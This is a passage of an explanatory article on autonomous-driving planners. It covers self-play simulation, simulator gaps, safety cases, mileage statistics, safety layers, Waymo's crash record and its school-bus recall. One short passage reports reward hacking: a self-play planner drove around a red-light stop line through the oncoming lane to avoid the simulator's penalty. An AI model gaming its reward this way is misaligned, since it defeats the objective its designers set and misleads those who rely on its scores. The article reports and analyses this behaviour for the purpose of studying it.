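Zhang and colleagues measured how little variety such a network can produce. They work with a world-action model, which predicts both the future video and the car's own path. When they had it generate eight paths for the same scene, the paths differed by only two centimetres on average. Since the network would not supply its own instructive mistakes, the team took failing paths from the library and trained the planner to keep away from them. If a failing path lies a distance a from the human's, and the plan lies a distance d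 from the failing path, the penalty is:

max(0, 0.9a − d)

For a failure 0.8 metres from the human's path, the penalty applies whenever the plan comes within 0.72 metres of the failure. A planner that copies the human exactly incurs no penalty, because d equals a.

The resulting planner scored 40.4 on navhard, about 1.6 points above the best comparable model. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from reconstructed real scenes, it scored 30.6, compared with 27.2 for DriveWAM. The team did not need the world model to simulate crashes correctly, because they had already used the NAVSIM scoring code to determine which paths fail.

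### Self-play without recorded driving

Self-play is the strongest challenge to the value of recorded driving, because it can train a planner without any. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a planner at Apple in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. Up to 150 road users share one of eight synthetic maps, and a single network with six million weights controls all of them, including trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Each gains reward for reaching its own destinations and keeping to its lane, and loses reward for collisions, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres.

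The team varied the weights on these rewards from one road user to the next, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. The network receives the settings of the road user it controls but not those of the others, so it has to handle unexpected behaviour. Early in training, when none of the copies can drive, near misses are constant.

Most simulated driving still becomes routine as the copies improve. The team therefore discarded up to 80% of the training steps, keeping those where an action turned out clearly better or worse than the network had predicted. Training mainly on such critical moments is known as dense learning. It resembles selecting recorded clips, except that the network's own prediction errors determine which steps are kept.

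A full run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 83 million hours of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight processors. Waymo's scaling study had 447,000 hours. At the team's price of less than $5 per million kilometres, a full run costs under $8,000. Many skills, such as merging several streams of traffic at a road closure, became reliable only after 90 million kilometres or more.

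The same planner, with no further training, beat the best earlier results on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks. Most of the earlier systems had been trained or designed for the benchmark they were tested on. In Waymax, which replays scenes from Waymo's public data, the planner had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The team judged that only five of the collisions were both avoidable and the planner's fault.

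In a separate long test, the planner drove more than three million kilometres, or 17.5 years, between incidents. However, every other road user in that test was a copy of the same network, set to put safety first, and the team had reduced the random disturbances. The figure measures how well the copies avoid incidents with one another, so it cannot be used as a crash rate among people. GIGAFLOW also gives the planner the positions of nearby road users, with some noise, instead of camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list both the transfer from simulation to reality and the missing perception as open problems.

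### What a simulator's settings decide

GIGAFLOW's engineers chose what the planner would experience by setting the maps, the traffic density, the noise, the range of vehicle sizes and the penalty for each offence. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call the reward minimalistic, but *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) counts nine individually tuned terms in it. These settings take the place of recorded clips, and a gap in them has the same effect as a gap in a dataset.

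Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found several such gaps when they followed the GIGAFLOW recipe on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to drive. On one set of CARLA routes, their two planners had driving scores of 29 and 30, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. The better of the two hit other road users about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did. It mostly lost points by breaking rules and leaving its route:

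- **Red lights.** The simulator fined a car for crossing a red stop line, and the line covered only the lane leading into the junction. In 16% of the 110 violations the team watched, the planner drove around the line through the oncoming lane. Exploiting a reward in this way is called reward hacking. Most of the other violations arose because CARLA defines the offence differently.
- **Right of way.** Nothing in the reward mentioned giving way. In 63 constructed meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road, nobody collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines from the planner changed the outcome once.
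- **Pedestrians.** The planner stopped for 39% of pedestrians who were waiting at a crossing. It yielded to 85% of those already walking, usually by passing behind them.
- **Physics.** Early planners took bends at impossible speeds until the team limited the tyres' grip. Planners trained without random variation in steering and acceleration made no real progress in CARLA.

By driving only with copies of itself, the planner learned a convention for junctions that worked among the copies but differed from Estonia's. A human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait, but the planner learned to expect the opposite.

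Scale may explain part of the shortfall. Sisask and colleagues' networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and trained on 57 and 630 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500 for GIGAFLOW. But more practice does not teach a planner that driving around a stop line is wrong. As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, GIGAFLOW had much the same rule for red lights, yet it rarely ran them, and they cannot explain the difference.

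### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues used human recordings to supply the conventions. Their reward consisted only of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They first trained a small imitation planner on some human driving, then trained a new planner by self-play, penalizing it whenever its choices strayed from what the imitation planner would do. The table shows how the planners did among replayed human traffic in 10,000 unseen scenes. SMART is an imitation method that the team trained on the same recordings.

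| Planner | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 30 hours | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving, about 200 nine-second clips, to self-play cut the planner's at-fault collisions by two-thirds. Adding sixty times as much human driving brought no further improvement. The planner left the road more often than with self-play alone, which the headline result omits. The replayed drivers cannot react to the planner, so the test measures whether it fits in with what people did, not how they would respond to it.

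*SPACeR* (2025) uses human data for the same purpose but on a much larger scale, and a big model of human driving supplies part of the reward. In both projects, the system learns conventions from recordings and learns to avoid collisions through practice.

Both results still depend on recorded data. Cornelisse and colleagues' 30-minute figure excludes the recorded roads and starting positions from Waymo's public data that they used for all their self-play. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* extends self-play to camera-based planners without using human paths as targets, but it starts from 335,000 recorded scenes. A "teacher" first learns by self-play from exact positions. A camera-based "student" then drives all the vehicles in Gigapixel, a simulated world drawn with boxes and lines, and learns to copy what the teacher would do in each situation the student reaches. Finally, the team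 retrains only the student's perception part on pairs of real and drawn images.

Most of the student's gain in HUGSIM came from closed-loop training, and a smaller part came from self-play. A version trained on drawn scenes by plain imitation scored 18.6. Closed-loop training, in which the student drove one car among replayed traffic, raised the score to 30.1. Self-play, in which it drove every vehicle, raised it to 33.2.

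A stronger planner, DrivoR, improved less, from 35.7 with human recordings to 38.5 with self-play. With self-play, it scored higher on navhard from the displaced positions (63.5 against 59.4) but lower from the real ones (77.8 against 80.9). The boxes also cannot represent debris, odd obstacles, weather or light, so self-play in Gigapixel can produce unlimited near misses with cars but cannot simulate hazards such as a fallen ladder.

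### Errors in the cases that matter most

Engineers can check a simulator against recorded driving, but they use it for situations where recordings are scarce, so its errors in those situations are the hardest to find.

Some errors make a planner look worse than it is, and people find them because they investigate the crashes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed their 187 Waymax collisions and attributed 55.6% to simulated drivers, some of which swerved into the planner's car. In another 41.7%, the car already overlapped something at the start, usually a pedestrian.

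Simulation errors in the planner's favour cause no crash, so nobody reviews them. In SimScale, the surrounding vehicles follow a formula that makes them brake for a car in front. A planner could learn from this that it is safe to pull out into a small gap. Sisask and colleagues list relying too much on other drivers' cooperation as one likely cause of their planners' failures. Such a planner would pass a test that used the same formula, because every simulated driver would make room. A team can check for this by adding simulated drivers who are distracted or refuse to yield and measuring how quickly the collision rate rises.

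### One generator for training and testing

Simulation also creates a form of data leakage that splitting by street does not prevent, because a planner can learn patterns specific to the generator. SimScale trains on scenes from different drives than navhard's, but both render displaced positions with 3D Gaussian splatting and space them at the same intervals. SimScale also uses the test's own score to decide which continuations to keep.

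The planners gained 5.1 to 8.6 points on navhard and 0.8 to 2.9 on navtest, whose images are real. Some of that difference could come from the planners' familiarity with the generator. Some could also come from SimScale mainly training planners to recover, which navtest doesn't test.

A test in another simulator helps to separate the two. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* reports results for DrivoR with and without SimScale's data. The data raised DrivoR's score on navhard from 48.3 to 54.7. In HUGSIM the benefit partly carried over: the driving score rose from 35.7 to 38.1, but the share of each route that the planner completed fell from 49.8% to 46.4%. HUGSIM also uses Gaussian splatting, so this test is not fully independent.

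The scoring code can also leak into training. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) generates many variations of each recorded path and trains a planner on the scores that NAVSIM's evaluator gives them. The planner scored 95.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, and 95.6 with 129,409 SimScale scenes and a small change to the training objective. The human drivers in the recordings score 94.8. Some of the planner's lead over them may come from fitting the score, as with the planners that used it as a reward.

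Using different tools for training and testing is therefore as important as using different streets. The group that holds the hidden test scenes should use a different renderer, model of other drivers and scoring rule from those used in training, and should include some real recordings of near misses.

### Measuring the gap to reality

Image quality is the easiest part of the gap to measure. Engineers leave some real images out of the reconstruction, render the same views and compare them pixel by pixel. The usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and MSE as the mean squared error, it is:

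PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

Tian and colleagues rejected reconstructions below 27 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4.5% of the brightness range. They also trained planners on some of the rejected scenes, and these did worse than planners trained on scenes above the limit in all eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.6 points.

PSNR averages over the whole image, so it barely changes when a distant pedestrian is missing. Suppose a rendered image of 2,048 by 512 pixels has a PSNR of 27 decibels. If a pedestrian covering 1,000 pixels then disappears, and each of those pixels is wrong by half the brightness range, PSNR drops only to about 26.5 decibels. PSNR also requires a real image for comparison, and none exists for a viewpoint two metres to the side of where the car drove.

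The behaviour of simulated traffic needs its own measure. Waymo's Sim Agents challenge compares the statistics of simulated road users with those of recorded ones. GIGAFLOW's planner scored 0.62 for realism, ahead of several models trained on human driving. But ordinary traffic dominates these statistics, so a simulated driver that keeps realistic speeds and distances can score well even if it behaves unrealistically in the second before a crash.

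Engineers can also measure the gap by giving the planner a real image and the simulator's version of the same moment, then comparing the two plans. RAP and Gigapixel already use such pairs for training, and pairs held back from training would show how much of the gap remains. The gap can be large. Gigapixel's HUGSIM score fell from 33.2 to 18.5 without the step that matches the planner's internal features on real and drawn images.

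The most direct way to compare a simulator with the road is to replay failures recorded on the road. Suppose a test fleet logs 100 takeovers where engineers later agree that the planner would have hit something. They rebuild each scene in the simulator and run the same version of the planner. If the planner fails in only 60 of the rebuilt scenes, the simulator misses 40% of these failures, and the team should sort those 40 by cause. If 25 of them involve low sun, the simulator cannot yet provide evidence about driving in low sun, however many such scenes it can generate.

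## Making the safety case for a learned planner

A team whose simulator misses failures in low sun has to decide whether its car may still drive towards a sunset. It records that decision, and the evidence for it, in the safety case. The usual form is a tree. The claim at the top is that the car poses no unreasonable risk when it drives itself within its operational design domain. Engineers break this into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test, a count or an analysis to support. For a learned planner, the main branches might be:

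| Claim | Evidence from data work | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The domain is stated | Recordings that show which roads, weather and road users occur there | The car has to notice when it leaves the domain |
| The data cover the domain | Counts of clips against written requirements | Counts include only conditions that somebody named |
| The planner performs well in it | Hidden test scenes, closed-loop simulation, replayed failures | Rare situations get few tests, and simulators have errors |
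| The car catches the planner's mistakes | Recorded failures on which to try out a safety layer | The layer may miss what the planner missed |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Crash rates per mile from the fleet | Deaths are so rare that the rate takes hundreds of millions of miles to measure |

The branches fit together as a sum. Suppose situation i comes up e_i times per mile, the planner mishandles it with probability p_i, and a separate safety layer catches a share c_i of those mistakes. The rate of uncaught mistakes per mile is:

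R = Σ e_i · p_i · (1 − c_i)

The domain determines which situations the sum includes. Recordings give estimates of e, tests give p, and trials of the safety layer give c. The last claim compares R with a limit. A situation missing from the list adds nothing to the calculated total, however dangerous it is.

In a hypothetical example, a pedestrian crosses an unlit road in front of the car once every 1,000 miles, and the planner passes 3,000 independent tests of this situation. Those tests support a failure probability of at most one in 1,000, which allows up to one failure per million miles. That limit is higher than the rate of reported injuries for human drivers in the US, which is about 0.77 per million miles. Not every failure would injure somebody, and a safety layer that caught 90% of them would help a great deal, but the total must also include failures in many other situations.

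Waymo describes its own safety case in similar terms. Before a new configuration drives without a human, the company breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and assesses evidence on the vehicle's architecture, driving behaviour and operations. The description gives no values for the criteria, as with Waymo's account of its data loop.

### Covered situations can still go wrong

Counting clips against written requirements supports the second claim in the tree but not the third, because training lowers the average error over all the clips without forcing the error on any one clip to zero.

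The planner may also have learned the right response for the wrong reason. Suppose the training set has 3,000 encounters with pedestrians on unlit roads, and the car ahead braked in most of them. The planner could have learned to brake when the car ahead brakes, and it would then fail to brake for a pedestrian when there is no car ahead. Covariate shift can also cause the planner to approach a pedestrian from a position that no recording contains.

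*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that three end-to-end planners, TCP, UniAD and VAD, finished only 14% to 17% of the Bench2Drive benchmark's 220 short test routes without a violation. They had been trained on two million frames of expert driving from the same benchmark. Some of the failures come from covariate shift, and some from new locations and weather. But the paper also cites studies in which planners crashed or broke rules in scenarios they had been trained on.

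Test results are better evidence than training counts, but they have a similar problem with subgroups. Suppose 2% of the 3,000 test encounters, or 60, involve a pedestrian in dark clothing on a wet road. A planner that passes all 60 could still fail one such encounter in 20, because a planner with that failure rate has about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of passing them all. The figure of one in 1,000 applies to the whole mixture of encounters, and the failure rate in the hardest ones could be much higher.

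### How many miles a death rate takes

The last claim in the tree is about the whole car, so the obvious evidence is driving. Let r be the probability of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, a team needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

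The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its car's rate is no higher, a team would have to drive 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. This is the figure in the RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, even if the car is as safe as the team hopes.

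Passing this test would show only that the car is no worse than an average driver. To show that it is better, the team has to distinguish two rates. In n miles, a car with death rate λ has about λn deaths, with a standard deviation of √(λn). The shortfall compared with human drivers, (λ₀ − λ)n, has to be large relative to that random variation. Kalra and Paddock ask for 95% confidence, and for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, which gives:

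n = λ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a company can measure injury rates much sooner than death rates. Using injuries to judge fatal risk requires the extra assumption that a car with a low injury rate will also have a low death rate. This is plausible for most crashes but less certain for unusual failures, such as a car at motorway speed not recognising a lorry lying on its side. Such a failure might cause few crashes but kill people in most of them.

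In a 2024 paper, Liu and Feng called the scarcity of dangerous events the "curse of rarity". The problem grows as a planner improves, because one that crashes half as often needs twice as many miles to produce the same number of crashes to learn from. Simulation and selected clips can replace some of those miles, but their errors then affect the safety case too.

### Past miles and the new planner

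The formula assumes that one system drove all n miles, but a company that runs a data loop replaces its planner repeatedly. Suppose the fleet has covered 275 million miles without a death, 250 million with the old version and 25 million with the new one. The new version's own miles support only an upper bound of 3 / 25 million, or 12 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 11 times the human rate.

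Miles driven with the old planner still provide some evidence about the new one, because the new planner usually learned from much the same data and drives in the same car. How much evidence they provide depends on how similar the two versions are, which is hard to establish for a neural network. An engineer who edits the red-light rule in a rule-based planner can show which code stayed the same, but retraining a neural network can change every weight, so a batch of clips about roadworks may alter how the car approaches a zebra crossing. In the PAD experiments, for example, performance on some test scenes got worse even though the average score rose.

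Waymo's published record has the same weakness because it pools the miles of all software and hardware releases. Waymo explains that splitting them would reduce statistical power, and notes that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service has reduced crashes so far. Waymo does not use the total to approve a new release, which has to pass the company's acceptance criteria. The crash record then serves as a check on whether that approval process works.

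The case for any new planner rests mostly on tests, while the miles driven by earlier planners support the argument that the company's process has released safe planners. This division is sensible, but the second argument weakens when the process changes, for example when the company moves from a modular system to an end-to-end one.

### How far formal verification reaches

A proof could, in principle, do what neither tests nor miles can. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has some property for every input in a stated set. Take a car travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes start to act after a delay t and then slow it at rate b, so it needs a gap of at least:

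v·t + v² / (2b)

A car travelling at 15 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, needs 7.5 + 18.75, or about 26 metres, to stop. An engineer can prove that software will stop the car in time if it always brakes before the gap ahead shrinks to the stopping distance. The proof covers every speed and distance in the stated range, including those nobody has tested.

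It also depends on the distance being right, which is a problem for end-to-end planners because their input is a set of camera images with millions of pixels. To prove that such a planner stops for pedestrians, an engineer would have to define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, and nobody has a formula for that set. The planner's choices also change the images it receives next, and other road users react to those choices.

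Guan and colleagues found that formal verification of these planners is much less developed than benchmarking. They name two techniques that work for low-level control. Reachability analysis calculates every state the car could get into within a given time. A control barrier function is a formula that stays positive as long as the car is in a safe state, so a controller can act to keep it from reaching zero. Both are difficult to scale to a planner that works from images among many other road users. The survey leaves out proprietary systems that disclose too little for comparison, so companies may have made more progress than it reports.

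The practical compromise is to prove properties of only a smaller part of the system. The neural network proposes a path, and simpler software checks it against limits that engineers have written down and, where possible, verified.

### Checking the parts or the whole

In a modular system, more of the parts are of this checkable kind. Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety*, describe formal verification and redundant sensors as ways of containing errors that pass from one module to the next. For end-to-end systems, their survey turns to planners whose cost maps people can interpret and to simulation in world models. The difference affects most branches of the safety case:

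| What the reviewer wants to know | Modular system | End-to-end system |
|---|---|---|
| Does the car detect pedestrians? | Test the detector against labels | Infer it from the plans, or test an internal object list if there is one |
| Does it give way to them? | Review the rule, and perhaps prove it for correct positions | Test the planner in many scenes |
| Why did it fail? | Compare each module's output with the truth | Often unclear, since all layers trained together |
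| What must be tested again after a change? | The changed module, its connections and the whole car | Everything |

If an end-to-end system keeps an object list, a reviewer can check whether it includes the pedestrian, but Guan and colleagues point out that correct intermediate results do not guarantee a safe action. The planner may have learned to rely on other signals. To use the list as evidence, the team would also have to show that the plan changes when they edit the pedestrian's listed position. This test would be similar to the probing experiments that edited a planner's internal predictions.

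Modular systems can also be unsafe as a whole even when each part works correctly. For example, a detector that meets its requirements and a planner that follows its rules perfectly may still fail together if the detector's few misses all come when the planner needs it most. In the ARGUS tests, adding a safety layer built for end-to-end planners more than doubled the driving score of Apollo, an open-source modular system.

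The advantage of a modular system is that reviewers can find out more about it. Finding out whether it drives more safely requires closed-loop tests and miles of driving. Guan and colleagues suggest that developers choose which interfaces must stay stable for safety and debugging, and say they can still train the system end to end around them.

### Catching mistakes on the road

ARGUS is a layer of this kind. It examines every path the planner proposes and takes over when it judges the path dangerous:

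1. It builds a map of nearby road users and obstacles from the cameras.
2. It predicts three seconds ahead, assuming that vehicles keep their current acceleration and steering and that pedestrians keep walking straight. It enlarges the predicted boxes, up to double size for other vehicles, to allow for errors.
3. It looks for three hazards: a collision, a missed stop sign or red light, and a car that has stalled for no good reason.
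4. If enough recent frames contain a hazard, a rule-based driver takes control. It steers around static obstacles and sets its speed by a formula for following the vehicle ahead.
5. The planner gets control back after a run of frames without any hazard.

The researchers also tested a version that received exact positions from the simulator instead of the camera-based map. The table gives results on the 220 short routes.

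| Planner | Routes without a violation: alone | With ARGUS | With exact positions | Collisions per km: alone | With ARGUS | With exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 38.6% | 8.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 52.3% | 10.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 44.6% | 10.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

The layer more than doubled the share of clean routes and roughly halved the collisions. No planner finished any of the 20 longer routes cleanly, with or without the layer. The paper's headline gain of 150% in driving score averages over both sets, and the long routes raise that average because their starting scores were close to zero. UniAD's score on them rose from 0.5 to 2.1 out of 100, a gain of over 300%. The average gain on the short routes was 54%.

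The paper also offers a formal guarantee that the car stays safe, given accurate perception and dynamics. Yet even with exact positions, the cars had about four collisions per kilometre. A car can know where everyone is without knowing what they will do next, and the guarantee covers only collisions with the vehicle ahead. The speed formula uses a braking rate of 20 metres per second squared, about twice what ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road, so a real car would need different settings and longer gaps.

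A safety case needs the layer's miss rate, the 1 − c in the sum above. Wang and colleagues report an F₃ score of 0.899 for the takeover decisions. The F₃ score combines missed hazards and false alarms, with more weight on the misses, and a layer with that score could miss up to about 11% of violations. The miss rate also includes hazards that the layer catches but fails to avoid.

*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) combines a layer of this kind with changes to training. It trains the planner DiffusionDrive with added penalties for leaving the road, coming close to other road users and moving abruptly. While driving, the system generates variations on the planner's best path, with small changes in heading, speed and sideways position. It checks these variations and the planner's second and third choices against a map and the predicted positions of other road users, then picks the safest.

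A scene counts as a catastrophic failure if it scores zero on the first version of NAVSIM. Such failures fell from 653 to 340 of 12,146 test scenes, or from 5.4% to 2.8%. Most of the improvement came from keeping the car in the drivable area. Scenes in which it left that area, all of which score zero, fell from 448 to 154. The other failures fell only from 205 to 186. These include collisions, where a safety layer matters most.

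The result may also look better than it would on a real road, because NAVSIM uses a map to judge whether the car stays on the road and DriveSafer uses the underlying map to choose paths. On a real road the map could be out of date, and the car has to know its position to within a fraction of a lane. Sural and Rajkumar assume the car knows its position that precisely, and they have yet to test the system on a road. They also don't report the training penalties and the run-time checks separately, so a safety case could not credit the layer with a particular share of the gain.

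A safety layer also creates new risks. It can cause rear-end crashes or leave the car stuck if it brakes too readily, and it adds little protection if it rarely intervenes. Guan and colleagues want papers to report what triggers the layer, how often it intervenes, and how its interventions affect progress and comfort. They also warn that the layer can hide a planner's weaknesses. If it stops the car for every pedestrian the planner ignores, the fleet's crash record will not reveal the planner's failures. The team should therefore log each intervention as a planner failure and send the clip back into the data loop.

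The multiplication in the sum assumes that p and c come from the same situations. If the planner fails because glare hides a cyclist, a layer that uses the same cameras will probably fail too. It could catch almost none of the failures in that situation even if it catches 90% on average. A radar that triggers the brakes on its own is cruder than a learned planner but more useful here, because it fails for different reasons.

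### Waymo's crash record

Only a few companies have enough driverless miles to test the last claim directly. Waymo has published the largest record, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates below are crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
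|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It also weights the benchmark by where its cars drive in each city, since dense districts have more crashes.

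The serious-injury result is based on only about three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Chance could produce a count of three even if the expected number were as high as about nine, which would still be 85% below the benchmark. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its total is just short of the 275 million miles that would be enough if there were no deaths. The pooled miles also come from many versions of the software.

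The record is impressive but needs careful reading, partly because the correction for unreported crashes has a large effect. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Without the correction, the number would be roughly 510 and the reduction about 74%. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that Waymo had not previously expressed its results as crashes avoided. The article's headline gives the figure as 841 injuries, but it counts crashes, and one crash can injure several people.

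Another objection is that Waymo's cars often drive empty, while a human-driven car always has somebody in it who could get hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to people outside its cars and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The reduction in airbag deployments is the same 82%, which suggests that empty cars explain little of the difference.

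The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. This is the right comparison for the effect on a city's roads, but a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo has too little data on sober drivers' mileage to make that comparison. For newer cars, Waymo's insurance-claims study with the reinsurer Swiss Re found 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than for human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day. The cities have little snow, so the record can't support a claim about winter roads.

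*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a more independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation. Its researchers reviewed 736 crash reports from several companies and judged that only 22% were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure.

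The city results vary more. IIHS found a crash rate 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The studies count different kinds of crash over different periods, and Waymo's weighting by district may also raise the San Francisco benchmark. Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between cities (0.52 to 0.86 per million miles) than the human benchmark does (1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco), so the reduction Waymo reports for a city depends mostly on the benchmark.

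Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is sceptical of the IIHS result because data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human crashes. The sorting did involve judgement, such as deciding that a person who complained of pain and then left would probably not have called the police. Some errors of that kind would not erase a two-thirds reduction, but they might erase the smaller difference in San Francisco.

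Crash rates also miss dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus, which led Waymo to recall its software.

### What the law asks about training data

European rules come closest to requiring a safety case. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets out how authorities approve fully automated vehicles, combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with tests and reports from vehicles in service. As adopted in 2022, it suggests an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the formula above, showing this by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 750 million miles at 25 miles an hour, so manufacturers have to rely on other evidence. The rules concern the vehicle and the manufacturer's processes, so training data matter only as part of that evidence. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, also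 relies on audits and tests.

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires training, validation and test sets for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These requirements do not apply directly to cars, which fall under the EU's separate vehicle-approval law, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes future rules under that law. Those rules might require carmakers to show an authority the kind of evidence that ISO/PAS 8800 now recommends.

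In the US, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the main rules specific to automated driving require companies to report crashes. California has required this of companies that test self-driving cars since 2014, and the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, has required crash reports since 2021. The rules don't require a company to disclose its mileage, how many of those miles had a human driver on board, or anything about its training data. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, and IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company.

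## Updating a released planner and checking that a repair worked

Once a company decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, US law requires it to report the defect to NHTSA and describe the remedy. This is a recall even when the remedy is a software update that needs no garage visit. Waymo's recall over school buses concerns a fault that an update introduced, and its public dates are unusually detailed.

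### A fault that arrived with an update

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features did not interfere with staying stopped for school buses until the software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a stopped Waymo car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the lights were still flashing.

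On 22 September a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, past the extended stop arm and close to students getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report, and on 17 October it opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles. NHTSA reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened before, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

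Waymo found its first known event, which has the same date, through its own monitoring. In October its engineers investigated why the cars were passing school buses more often and identified the fault. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to release a correction before the next scheduled update. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. It filed recall 25E084 on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. By then it knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions.

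### From a failure to its cause

A team that finds a failure like this one would usually work through these steps:

1. **Reproduce it.** Engineers rebuild the scene from the car's log and run the same software version in it. The replay has to last long enough. Children may take half a minute to board, and a four-second test like NAVSIM's could end with the car correctly stopped.
2. **Find similar cases.** A fleet trigger for hard braking would not help, because the car pulls away gently. A search for every stopped school bus returns the failures and also the encounters that went well, so it gives a failure rate.
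3. **Diagnose it.** The fault may lie in the data, the labels, a rule, a map or the work of a person.
4. **Repair it,** by retraining the planner or by changing something outside it.
5. **Test the new version** on the repaired situation and on everything else.
6. **Release it in stages and watch,** so that a new fault reaches a few cars first.

Diagnosis is easiest when engineers can replace one part of the system with the truth and run the scene again. For the school bus, the checks might be:

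| Suspect | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Count the recorded waits at school buses, then retrain with more of them | Record or simulate more |
| Labels | Have people relabel the bus scenes without seeing the old labels | Correct the labels and retrain |
| Prediction | Give the planner the bus's true intention and see whether the car now waits | Improve the predictor |
| Rules | See whether the car still pulls away when the predictions are right | Change which rule takes priority |
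| Maps | Compare the map with the road on that day | Update the map |
| Remote staff | Review what the car asked and what the person answered | Change the question or the instructions |

Some end-to-end systems have no separate prediction to replace, so engineers have to retrain with and without a suspected cause. This is slower and gives noisier results.

Waymo's update changed a priority so that keeping out of a bus's way no longer outweighed staying stopped for it. No public document shows that training data caused the fault. Waymo does not mention training data in its recall report or give further details of the changes to its prediction method. The predictor may well be a trained network, in which case the changes could have included new data, but that is a guess.

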